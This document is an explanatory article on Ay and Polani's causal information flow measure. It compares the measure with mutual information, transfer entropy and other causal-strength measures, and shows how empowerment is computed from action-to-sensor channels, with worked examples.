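# Ay and Polani's causal information flow and its role in measures of empowerment

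## What has to be known before measuring a causal flow of information

Causal information flow measures, in bits, how strongly one part of a system affects another. Ay and Polani defined it in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006) to determine how much, if any, of the information shared by two parts of a system travelled from one to the other, a question that ordinary statistics leave open. Their measure also gives a general causal basis to empowerment, an older quantity from Polani's group, which is the most information that an agent's actions could send to its own later sensor readings.

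Two parts of a system can share information even if none has flowed between them, just as two newspapers that print the same agency story agree word for word though neither copied the other. To tell whether shared information has flowed from one part to another, Ay and Polani start from the way hydrologists follow water. Hydrologists put a dye or radioactive substance that a river does not normally contain into the water and look for it downstream. Similarly, an experimenter can inject noise unrelated to anything else in the system at one point and look for it elsewhere. Any information that a distant part then shares with the noise must have come from the point of injection.

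The comparison with dye in a river is limited because information does not add up the way matter does. A little dye barely disturbs the river and travels in proportion to the water, so it shows how much water was moving before the dye was added. Suppose instead that a wire carries a fair coin toss A to a receiver B, and that a second fair coin toss N is added as a tracer by flipping the signal on its way in whenever N lands heads. B is then equally likely to read 0 or 1 whatever the value of N, so B shares no information with N, even though the wire passes on everything it receives. If N replaces A, B receives all of N, but the original signal is gone. This experiment would still measure one bit if A had always been 0, in which case the wire was carrying no information before the replacement.

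Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow in the undisturbed system from a model of how its parts work. This calculation requires some information theory and some theory of causation.

### Bits, shared bits and channels

The entropy of a variable X is a measure of how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) describes the entropy of a variable as the average number of bits needed to optimally encode independent draws of that variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair eight-sided die 3 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits.

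Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable when someone learns the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For a randomly drawn playing card, the suit has 2 bits of entropy and the colour has 1 bit. Learning the colour leaves two possible suits, so it removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the suit. Learning the suit reveals the colour, which also removes 1 bit. The two reductions are equal for every pair of variables, which is why Schreiber finds no directional sense in mutual information.

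Adding a time delay to mutual information does not make it a reliable measure of causal flow, even though a cause comes before its effect. Schreiber simulated a row of cells in which each cell influenced only the next. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that alternated from cell to cell and from step to step. The delayed mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, though no information was passing between them.

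Conditional mutual information is what X and Y share, on average, for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = \sum_z p(z)\, I(X;Y|Z=z)$$

Knowing Z can lower or raise the figure. Two photocopies of a note recording one coin toss share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits for someone who has read the note. On the wire above, N and B share 0 bits, but they share 1 bit for someone who knows A, because A and B together reveal whether a flip took place. Neither A nor N alone gives any information about B, but together they determine it, so the information from each does not add up to the information from both.

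A channel is a rule that gives the probability p(y|x) of each output y for each input x. It leaves open how often each input occurs. Once someone fixes the input distribution p(x), the mutual information between input and output follows, and the channel's capacity is the largest value that any input distribution can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the two simplest cases. A noiseless channel with two inputs has a capacity of 1 bit, which it reaches when both inputs are equally likely, and a channel whose output never changes has a capacity of 0. If a sender uses one of the two inputs nine times in ten, the noiseless channel carries only 0.47 bits, although its capacity is still 1 bit.

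In their 2005 conference paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv call mutual information acausal because it is symmetric, and capacity causal because it requires complete control over the input. But capacity is causal only if p(y|x) describes what happens when someone sets the input to x. We can also calculate a capacity from a p(y|x) estimated by observation alone, but it may have nothing to do with causes.

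### Seeing and setting

Atmospheric pressure affects both the reading of a barometer and the chance of a storm, a stock example in the philosophy of causation (see Woodward 2007). Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days and that the barometer always shows it correctly. Storms come on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 20 per cent of the others. An observer who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. The mutual information between reading and storm is 0.28 bits, and the observed probabilities of a storm given each reading, treated as a channel, also have a capacity of 0.28 bits. But if someone pushes the needle, the probability of a storm is 0.5 whether they push it to "low" or "high". Papineau (1978) states the regularity between barometers and storms with the proviso that the barometer "hasn't been fiddled with", and a theory of causes has to describe that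 fiddling.

Ay and Polani take their description from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal network is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The variables with arrows into a node v are its parents, pa(v). Every variable has a mechanism, a rule that gives the probability of each of its values once its parents have theirs. Ay and Polani restrict themselves to finitely many variables with finitely many values, though they expect the formalism to extend naturally to continuous values. The probability of a complete set of values x is the product of all the mechanisms:

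$$p(x) = \prod_{v} p_v\big(x_v \,|\, x_{pa(v)}\big)$$

With P for pressure, R for the reading and W for the weather, the barometer's network has one arrow from P to R and one from P to W, and the product is

$$p(P,R,W) = p(P)\,p(R|P)\,p(W|P)$$

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside. The variable's own mechanism stops operating, so its factor drops out of the product, and all the other factors stay as they were. Setting the needle to "low" deletes p(R|P):

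$$p(P,W\,|\,do(R=\text{low})) = p(P)\,p(W|P)$$

Summing over the two states of the pressure gives the chance of a storm, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The general rule has the same form. If C is the set of variables that someone sets and D is the set of all the rest, then

$$p(x_D\,|\,do(x_C)) = \prod_{v \in D} p_v\big(x_v \,|\, x_{pa(v)}\big)$$

where any parent in C takes the value it was set to.

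If someone could set the pressure to "low", the recipe would delete p(P) and give a storm probability of 0.8. Observing low pressure gives the same probability because pressure has no parents in the network. Outside noise makes a good tracer for the same reason. A variable set by pure noise has no parents, so any information another variable shares with it must have come along the arrows leading out of it.

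The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a falling branch that jams the barometer's needle would count. Intervening also differs from observing, however careful the observation. With a faultless barometer, a low reading never occurs on a high-pressure day, so the records define no frequency of storms for that combination. The product formula still gives a probability of 0.2, because the mechanism p(W|P) does not involve the needle. Ay and Polani deliberately define interventional probabilities by mechanisms, for every value that could be set, including values that never occur together in the undisturbed system.

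Measuring a causal flow requires knowing the system's mechanisms, which the observed joint distribution does not in general determine. Experiment is one way to find them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) note in *Keep Your Options Open* that under certain conditions Pearl's calculus recovers a causal effect from observation alone, for instance when the whole state of the system is visible at successive time steps, as in a simulation. Outside such cases, the accuracy of a measured causal flow depends on the accuracy of the causal network used to calculate it.

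### Transfer entropy

Many researchers have only recordings of a system and no means of intervening in it. Schreiber's transfer entropy is for them. It rests on prediction: if J sends nothing to I, then J's past should not improve a forecast of I's next state that already uses I's own past. Transfer entropy is the average improvement, in bits:

$$T_{J\to I} = \sum p\big(i_{n+1}, i_n^{(k)}, j_n^{(l)}\big)\,\log_2 \frac{p\big(i_{n+1}\,|\,i_n^{(k)}, j_n^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(i_{n+1}\,|\,i_n^{(k)}\big)}$$

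The symbol i⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k states of I, and j⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l states of J. The review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that with one past step of each, the formula reduces to a conditional mutual information, I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ) for a transfer from Y to X. If Y is the result of a new fair coin toss at every step and X copies Y's previous value, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from Y to X and 0 bits from X to Y.

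Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, and conditioning on I's own past is meant to remove what the two processes share through a common history. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a considerable range of measuring scales. He added that both signals could instead be responding to a common external trigger. The formula can account for a known trigger by conditioning on it as well, but it can't account for an unknown one because all its probabilities come from observation.

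### The order of the papers

Polani measured flows by injection before he and Ay worked out the general case. Two papers from 2004 report simulations of agents that move on a grid and sense the direction of a signal. In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv drew the loop between an agent and its surroundings as a network of sensor, action, memory and the rest of the environment. An agent's actions change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it acts. Giving every time step its own copy of each variable keeps this loop from forming a forbidden cycle in the network. The researchers made the agent's starting position random and measured how many bits about that position its memory held at the end of a run.

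In the other paper, *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv filled an agent's memory with random bits as a tracer, erased the memory at step 15, and measured how much of the original content had returned at step 30. Anything that returned must have passed through the world outside the memory. Artificial evolution found controllers that managed this by storing the bits in the agent's position on the grid. In a version with two agents, the first could leave a message for the second only by pushing a box, and at most 1 bit got through when the first agent's starting point varied. Both papers call injecting a tracer a special case and do not cover how to measure flows without it.

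Empowerment followed in 2005, in the conference paper already named and in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. Salge, Glackin and Polani trace the idea to these two papers in their 2013 survey, *Empowerment*. Both papers define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, and draw that channel in a network where the actions have no parents.

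Ay and Polani's preprint dates from May 2006, and *Advances in Complex Systems* published the paper in 2008. They list the Hertfordshire work of 2004 and 2005 among recent uses of "simplified forms" of information flow measures, and take these uses as a sign that the field needed a well-founded measure. The definition of empowerment therefore came from channel capacity and Pearl's networks, before the general formula.

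*Keep Your Options Open*, which appeared on 24 December of that year, connects the two lines of work. Klyubin and colleagues point to the information-flow formalism on causal networks for a more general treatment of empowerment, citing Ay and Polani and two earlier papers of their own. They also return to the tracer, whose defect does no harm here. Empowerment disregards what the agent actually does, so they draw its actions from an unlimited, independent source of randomness and ask how much of that randomness could reach the sensors. They refer the reader to Ay and Polani for the flow that a system actually has.

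## Computing an information flow and choosing what to hold fixed

An information flow is the mutual information between a source and a target when an intervention sets the source. During the measurement, the experimenter may also hold other variables at chosen values. With A for the source, B for the target and S for these imposed variables, Ay and Polani define the flow as

$$I(A \to B \,|\, do(S)) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a|do(s)) \sum_b p(b|do(a,s))\,\log_2 \frac{p(b|do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a'|do(s))\,p(b|do(a',s))}$$

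The calculation takes five steps:

1. Draw the causal network and write down the mechanism of every variable, including what it does for combinations of parent values that never occur.
2. Choose A, B and S. The set S may be empty.
3. Use the product formula for interventions to find p(b|do(a,s)). For each s, this is a channel from A to B.
4. For each s, find p(a|do(s)), which is how often A would take each value if someone held S at s and left A alone. These are the input weights of the channel.
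5. Compute the mutual information for each s, then average over p(s), the frequencies that S has in the undisturbed system.

In the barometer network, with no other variable held fixed, the flow from pressure to weather is 0.28 bits and the flow from reading to weather is 0. The second flow is 0 because setting the reading leaves the chance of a storm at 0.5, so the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1.

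Because of the weights in step 4, the result describes the flow that a system actually has. A wire whose input is always 0 has a flow of 0 bits, even though setting the input to 1 would change the output. Niemiro (2024), in *Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality*, objects to this dependence on the weights because a perfectly reliable link scores low whenever its source rarely varies. Empowerment avoids this dependence by maximising over the weights.

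### Which paths count

Ay and Polani call B causally independent of A, imposing S, if setting A to different values does not change the distribution of B while S stays fixed. Their main theorem is that B is causally independent of A under every choice of mechanisms exactly when all directed paths in the network from A to B pass through S.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that every directed path from A to B passes through S. With S held fixed, the variables that A can still influence have no influence on B, so their factors in the product formula sum to 1 and the value of A drops out. For the second half, suppose that some directed path avoids S. Let each variable on that path copy the one before it, and let all the other variables be fair coin tosses. B then depends on the value assigned to A.

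A positive flow therefore means that a directed path from A to B avoids S. A zero flow doesn't rule out such a path, because particular mechanisms can cancel each other out. Ay and Polani state that zero flow implies causal independence if every value of S has a positive probability. The wire with a constant input shows that this implication also requires every value of A to have a positive weight.

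In Ay and Polani's diamond-shaped network, W is a fair coin toss, X and Y each copy W, and Z is X XOR Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they agree. Without intervention, Z is always 0. X and Y share 1 bit of information, but the flow I(X → Y) is 0 because no directed path runs from X to Y. W and Z share no information, whether or not Y is known, because Z never varies. But holding Y at 0 makes Z equal to W, and holding Y at 1 makes Z the opposite of W. W remains a fair coin in both cases, so I(W → Z | do(Y)) is 1 bit. When Y is not held fixed, the flow from W to Z is 0 because W's effects through X and Y cancel exactly.

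Imposing a variable can also lower a flow. Suppose a source consists of two independent fair coin flips, and the target receives the first directly and the second through an intermediate variable Y. The flow is 2 bits when nothing is imposed and 1 bit when Y is imposed. The flow measures the total effect of A on B when S is empty, and only the direct effect when S contains every other variable.

The flow also depends on what mechanisms would do in situations that never arise. If W, X and Y stay as they were in the diamond but Z copies X, the flow from X to Z, imposing Y, is 1 bit. If Z instead becomes a fair coin toss when X and Y differ, but otherwise still copies X, the flow falls to 0.31 bits. The records stay the same, because X and Y never differ in the undisturbed system. With Y held at 0, for example, X = 0 makes Z certain and X = 1 leaves it random. Z then has 0.81 bits of entropy,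 of which 0.5 bits remain on average once X is known.

### Two systems with identical records

Ay and Polani use a similar pair of systems to test transfer entropy. Two binary processes, X and Y, start in opposite states, with (0,1) and (1,0) equally likely. In the first system, each process copies the other's state at every step. In the second, each process inverts its own state, regardless of the other's state. Both systems produce the same alternating records, and the transfer entropy is 0 bits in both because X's own past predicts its next state perfectly.

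The flow from Yₖ to Xₖ₊₁, imposing Xₖ, differs between the copying and inverting systems. In the copying system, Yₖ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when Xₖ is imposed, and Xₖ₊₁ takes the value of Yₖ, so the flow is 1 bit. In the inverting system, Xₖ alone determines Xₖ₊₁, so the flow is 0.

This result requires imposing only the receiver's present value. The 2006 preprint imposes the receiver's whole history and reports 1 bit for the copying system. Its formula gives 1 bit at the first step, when the history is a single value. From the second step on, however, Yₖ is a copy of Xₖ₋₁, which is now imposed, so the sender can no longer vary and the formula gives 0 bits, as it does for the inverting system.

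Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, give a rule that avoids this problem. To measure a direct flow, they impose the target's other direct causes, which include its own past states only if those directly affect it. In the copying system, Yₖ is the only direct cause of Xₖ₊₁, so there are no other causes to impose.

Chicharro and Ledberg (2012) argue in *When Two Become One* that when two subsystems drive each other, their natural activity usually cannot be divided into the effects of each on the other. They accept such a division only if the causing subsystem runs independently of the rest. On their view, the 1 bit in the copying system describes what would happen at one step if someone set Yₖ, not how much of the alternation is due to Y.

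Transfer entropy can also miss a one-way influence. In Niemiro's example, X keeps its previous value with probability a, and Y copies X's previous value with the same probability. At a = 0.9, the information flow from X to Y, with Y's present value imposed, is 0.53 bits, while the transfer entropy is at most 0.33 bits. At a = 0.99, the flow rises to 0.92 bits, while the transfer entropy is at most 0.11 bits. As a increases, Y's past reveals more about X, so X adds less to a forecast of Y.

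Wieczorek and Roth reply in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* (2019) that such examples apply the wrong measure. They first check for confounding by testing whether the target has the same distribution when the source is set as when it is only observed. If it does, they use ordinary mutual information. The copying system passes this check and scores 1 bit, while the inverting system fails because its two processes agree only because they share a starting state. But the check uses interventional probabilities, so it also requires knowing the network or running an experiment.

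Conversely, a positive transfer entropy can be hard to credit to the sender. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) question whether a transfer entropy of 1 bit must mean that 1 bit moved from one series to the other. For example, if X is a new fair coin toss at every step and Y's next state is X XOR Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although X's past alone gives no information about Y. The bit comes from X and Y's own past together. The information flow from X to Y is likewise 0 bits when nothing is imposed and 1 bit when Y's present value is imposed.

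### When two causes act together

*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses an XOR example to criticize the flow measure itself. Let Z be a fair coin toss, let X be a copy of Z with an error rate of 0.1, and let Y be X XOR Z. With nothing imposed, the flow from X to Y is 0 bits, because Z, and therefore Y, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value X is given. With Z imposed, X varies only through its copying errors, and the flow is 0.47 bits, falling to 0 as the copying becomes perfect.

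If we reverse the arrow between X and Z, X becomes the fair coin and Z the faulty copy. The joint distribution and the mechanism of Y stay the same, but holding Z fixed no longer affects X, and the flow with Z imposed becomes 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues judge measures of causal strength by five postulates:

- Deleting an arrow of zero strength must leave a network that is still compatible with the data.
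- If X → Y is the whole network, the strength of the arrow equals the mutual information of X and Y.
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on Y's mechanism and on the joint distribution of Y's direct causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information of X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

The flow with nothing imposed violates the first and fourth postulates, since X and Y share 0.47 bits given Z. The flow with Z imposed violates the third, because it depends on the arrow between the two causes.

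Their own measure cuts the arrow and leaves the variables alone. In place of the real X, Y's mechanism receives an independent random draw from X's usual distribution. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original system and the cut one, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y|x,z)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y|x',z)}$$

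They illustrate the cut with a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less well. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to giving the same number of doses to patients at random, regardless of their age or wishes. In the XOR network, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.5 for every combination that occurs, so the strength is 1 bit whichever way the arrow between X and Z points.

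That 1 bit measures how much the system's behaviour would change without the arrow. It cannot be an amount of information that Y receives, because Y has only 0.47 bits of entropy in the undisturbed system. The flow also depends on the arrow between X and Z, which makes sense for what it measures, since holding Z restricts X in one network and not in the other. This dependence is a fault only in a measure of how strong a single arrow is. Janzing and colleagues themselves say that a reasonable measure need not satisfy all their postulates.

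Niemiro finds a different fault using the same network with different labels. Without intervention, Y is 1 only a tenth of the time, but setting X to either value raises this to half. Intervening on X therefore changes Y, but the flow is 0 because both values of X have the same effect. Niemiro tries comparing the interventional distribution with the observed one instead, but the result has no upper limit. At an error rate of 0.01, it is 2.3 bits for a variable that can hold only one. He concludes that information theory and intervention are hard to reconcile.

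In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, Ay (2020) proposed a flow that uses only the target's mechanism and the observed distribution of its inputs. He argues that the problem lies in conditional probabilities such as p(y|z), which include any information z carries about x. He calls this a "ghost channel" because no mechanism in the system implements it. To remove it, he groups the values of Z that have the same effect on Y's mechanism for every value of X, and conditions on the group instead of the value. If Y copies X, and Z is also a copy of X, the mutual information of X and Y given Z is 0. But Y's mechanism doesn't depend on Z, so both values of Z fall into one group, and the new flow from X to Y given Z is 1 bit. For the same reason, the flow in the copying processes is 1 bit even when the receiver's whole history is taken into account.

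The revised flow also obeys a chain rule, so the flows from separate inputs add up to the total:

$$I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z \to Y) + I(X \to Y|Z)$$

The original flow has no such rule. In the XOR network where Z causes X, the flow from X and Z together to Y is 0.47 bits, but the flow from X (0 bits) and the flow from Z with X imposed (1 bit) add up to 1 bit.

Ay notes that some of the properties he proves are among the postulates of Janzing and colleagues. In the XOR network, his flow from X given Z is 0.47 bits whichever way the arrow between the causes points. The flow still falls to 0 as the copying becomes perfect. Janzing and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because the output would not stay at 0 without the arrow from X.

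| Effect of X on Y, in bits | Z causes X, error rate 0.1 | X causes Z, error rate 0.1 | Z causes X, error rate near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, nothing imposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow, Z imposed | 0.47 | 1 | near 0 |
| Arrow strength (Janzing and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revised flow given Z (Ay) | 0.47 | 0.47 | near 0 |

### Choosing a measure

Transfer entropy is the better choice for studying how a system processes information once its causal structure is known. Lizier and Prokopenko show this with a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells in which each cell updates from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background. Transfer entropy nearly vanishes in the background, where each cell's past predicts its future, and is high at the gliders, which carry information from other parts of the row.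 Information flow is about equally strong in both places, because changing a neighbour's state would change the cell's next state in either.

Lizier and Prokopenko therefore first use the flow to find each cell's causes, then measure transfer entropy from those causes only. Between cells two places apart, they found positive transfer entropy over a single step, but the flow was correctly 0, since no influence can travel that far in one step. For systems where intervention is impossible, they suggest conditioning transfer entropy on all the other direct causes and using the shortest history that includes the target's own causal past. In the automaton, this gave 0.521 bits, compared with a flow of 0.523 bits.

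Causal information gain is suited to measuring how much control over an outcome someone gains by setting a variable. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen defined it in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) as the outcome's ordinary entropy minus its average entropy under intervention. In the XOR network, it is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits, because setting X makes Y harder to predict.

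### Common errors

- **Giving a flow without its imposed set.** In the diamond, the flow from W to Z is 0 bits or 1 bit depending on whether Y is imposed.
- **Taking zero flow as proof that no influence exists.** Two routes may cancel, or the source may never vary. Try other imposed sets, and look at the input weights.
- **Imposing a variable that fixes the source.** If p(a|do(s)) puts all its weight on one value for every s, the flow is 0 whatever the target's mechanism.
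- **Weighting the inputs by p(a|s) instead of p(a|do(s)).** In the diamond, seeing Y reveals W, so this mistake turns the 1 bit from W to Z into 0.
- **Estimating the channel from records that lack some combinations.** When Lizier and Prokopenko allowed for influences from two cells away, the automaton never produced all the combinations they needed, and they had to use its update rule.
- **Averaging over the combinations that occur in the records.** The formula weights each combination by p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a,s)), which can give weight to combinations that the undisturbed system never produces.
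- **Adding up flows from different sources.** The original measure has no chain rule, so the sum can be larger or smaller than the joint flow.

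## From information flow to empowerment

Ay and Polani's flow and empowerment use the same channel, p(s|do(a)), which gives the probability of each sensor reading s when someone sets the agent's action to a. They differ only in the input distribution, or how often each action goes into the channel. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, describes three options:

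- Every action gets the same weight. Tononi and Sporns made this choice in 2003 and called the result effective information.
- Each action gets the weight it has in the agent's real behaviour, but no longer depends on its usual causes. This is Ay and Polani's choice and gives the actual flow.
- The actions get whichever weights make the mutual information largest. This gives the potential flow, which is the channel's capacity. When the channel runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, the potential flow is empowerment.

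In Capdepuy's "line world", each way of weighting the actions gives a different value. An agent lives on a line of three cells, senses which cell it is in, and can move left, move right or stay. At the left end there is a wall, so "left" and "stay" both leave the agent where it is. With equal weights, the agent moves a third of the time, and the effective information is 0.92 bits. If the agent actually goes right one time in ten, the actual flow is 0.47 bits. The weights that maximize the flow make it go right half the time, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

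Capdepuy calls the uniform choice rather arbitrary. In the line world, it gives 0.92 bits of effective information instead of 1 only because two of the listed actions do the same thing at the wall. Deleting "stay" would raise the effective information to 1 bit and leave the empowerment unchanged at 1 bit.

### Why intervene, and why maximise

Suppose a light is on or off with equal probability and stays that way for the next step. The agent sees the light and presses one button if it is on and another if it is off, but neither button is connected to anything. The action and the next sensor reading share 1 bit of information. If someone sets the action instead, the light is still on half the time whichever button they choose, so both the information flow and the empowerment are 0. A capacity calculated from the observed p(s|a) would be 1 bit, even though the agent has no control over the light.

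Now suppose one button turns the light on and the other turns it off, but the agent always presses the first. The reading never varies, so the mutual information and the actual flow are both 0. The empowerment is still 1 bit, because the agent could have pressed the other button.

For a sequence of n actions, Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

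The actions are chosen at random, independently of the state of the world, because a real controller reads the sensors. The state of the world can then affect both the action and the next reading, as the light did. A real controller also tends to repeat certain actions and may leave others unused. Klyubin and colleagues compare their approach to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the agent's body.

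A single random source selects the whole action sequence, because actions can have a joint effect that none of them has alone. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example in which the sensor shows 0 until the agent has acted twice, then shows the XOR of the two actions. The two-step empowerment is 1 bit, but if both actions are random, neither alone shares any information with the final reading. Adding up one-step values would therefore miss that bit.

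Salge and colleagues point out that an agent seeking high empowerment calculates what it could do from each state, then chooses its actual actions by a different rule, such as moving to the state with the highest empowerment. The maximising distribution is therefore not a rule for choosing actions.

### Computing empowerment

The calculation takes five steps:

1. Choose the available actions and the horizon n. List every sequence of n actions and treat each as a single action. With five actions and five steps, there are 3,125 sequences.
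2. Choose the target, usually the sensor reading after the last action.
3. Choose the context, which is what the agent knows about the situation before it acts. It may be nothing.
4. For each value of the context, find the probability of every reading after every sequence.
5. Find the capacity of each of these channels, then average the capacities according to how often each context occurs.

For step 4, an experimenter can run randomly chosen sequences and count the results. Salge and colleagues also accept observed data if nothing influences both the actions and the reading, and the reading does not influence the actions. If the actions and the reading share a common cause, Pearl's rules may still recover the channel.

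If every action sequence has only one possible result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. In the middle of the line world, the agent can reach three cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At either end it can reach two, which gives 1 bit.

If the results are noisy, counting is not enough, and the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It repeatedly shifts weight towards the actions with the most distinctive results:

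1. Give every action a positive weight p(a), for example the same weight. An action that starts at 0 would stay there, because the algorithm only multiplies weights.
2. Work out how far the results of each action differ from the average results under the current weights:

$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s|do(a))\,\log_2 \frac{p(s|do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s|do(a'))}$$

3. Multiply each weight by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
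4. Recalculate d(a) with the new weights. The current estimate of the capacity is the average of d(a) under these weights. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate stops changing appreciably.

At the left end of the line world, equal weights make the agent stay put two thirds of the time. "Left" and "stay" therefore have d = log₂ 1.5 = 0.58, and "right" has d = log₂ 3 = 1.58. Step 3 multiplies the first two weights by 1.5 and the third by 3, which after rescaling gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The two possible readings are now equally likely, and every action has d = 1. The algorithm has reached the capacity of 1 bit after one update, though most channels need more.

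Salge and colleagues write the update with exp(d), although their logarithms are base 2. The standard update uses 2^d for base-2 logarithms and exp(d) only for natural logarithms.

### What the agent knows before it acts

Suppose that the agent in the line world is at one of the two ends, with equal probability, and does not know which. The channel is then an average of the channels at the two ends, where the actions have these results:

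| Action | Result from the left end | Result from the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left cell | Middle cell |
| Stay | Left cell | Right cell |
| Right | Middle cell | Right cell |

Each action has two equally likely results, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the reading. Weighting the actions equally maximizes the information flow and makes all three cells equally likely, so the reading has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of uncertainty gives an empowerment of 0.58 bits. If the agent knows which end it is at, its empowerment is 1 bit.

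Knowing the context can help an agent choose actions that suit the situation and tell which results are due to its actions. In this example, only the second benefit matters. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability achieves 1 bit at either end without adapting its choice, but only if it knows where it started. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether it reached the middle by going right from the left end or left from the right end.

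Knowing the context can raise an agent's empowerment from zero to its maximum. This happens when a binary sensor shows the XOR of the agent's action and a fair coin flip. If the agent doesn't know the result of the flip, it sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever it does, so its empowerment is 0. If it knows the result, it can predict the effect of each action exactly, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

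Extra context never lowers average empowerment, because the agent can always ignore it. But the context must not include anything that the actions affect, so Klyubin and colleagues exclude such variables.

The empowerment of a known state does not depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats empowerment as a property of the state alone. But when the agent does not know its state, its past behaviour affects its empowerment by changing where it is likely to be. In Capdepuy's example, an agent that cannot sense its position but has just moved left twice must be at the left end of the line, so its empowerment is 1 bit instead of 0.58.

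### Choices that change the answer

Empowerment computed over a short horizon can miss options that take several steps to reach. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was higher where a passenger was waiting and in cells up to two moves away, since from there the taxi could reach and pick up the passenger within three steps. A very long horizon can make states hard to tell apart. Schneider and colleagues found this in a grid where the agent could reach most cells from any other in 32 steps, so nearly all states had the same empowerment. They instead add up the empowerment for many horizons, giving longer ones less weight.

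Some researchers measure the channel from an agent's actions to the later state of the world instead of to its sensors. Capdepuy proves that the capacity from actions to sensors cannot exceed either the capacity from actions to the world or the capacity from the world to the sensors. For example, an agent that can only sense by sight and only act by making sounds may change the world, but its empowerment over its own sensors is 0.

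The n-step formula is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to the whole action sequence in advance. A closed-loop agent can adjust its later actions to what it senses along the way. Suppose the first reading reveals the result of a hidden coin flip, and the final reading is the XOR of that result and the agent's second action. If only the final reading counts, an agent that commits in advance has an empowerment of 0. An agent that sees the coin first can choose the final reading, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues nevertheless expect feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation.

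Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable for closed-loop agents because it also counts information that travels from readings to actions. Capdepuy replaces it with directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and outputs Y₁, …, Yₙ, it is

$$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i;\,Y_i\,|\,Y^{i-1})$$

where Xⁱ stands for the first i inputs, and Yⁱ⁻¹ for the outputs before the i-th. Each term measures what the inputs so far add to a prediction of the next output from the earlier outputs.

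For example, suppose both readings are independent coin tosses that the agent cannot affect, and its second action copies the first reading. The actions and readings share 1 bit, but the directed information from actions to readings is 0 because the bit went from the first reading to the second action. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) shows that this backward flow equals the average difference between observing the actions and setting them. This holds when the model contains every common cause of the two sequences. If a hidden light drives both the actions and the readings, directed information can be positive even though the actions have no causal effect on the readings.

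Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over rules that choose each action from the earlier actions and readings. Tsur and colleagues describe a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for finding this maximum. It updates the rule for the last action first and works backwards.

In a continuous world without noise, even the smallest difference between two actions produces a distinguishable result, so a continuous range of actions can carry unlimited information. With a finite list of actions, empowerment is finite but usually the same in every state, because each action leads to a different result. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the simulated movements. They interpret this noise as the limited precision of real actuators or sensors.

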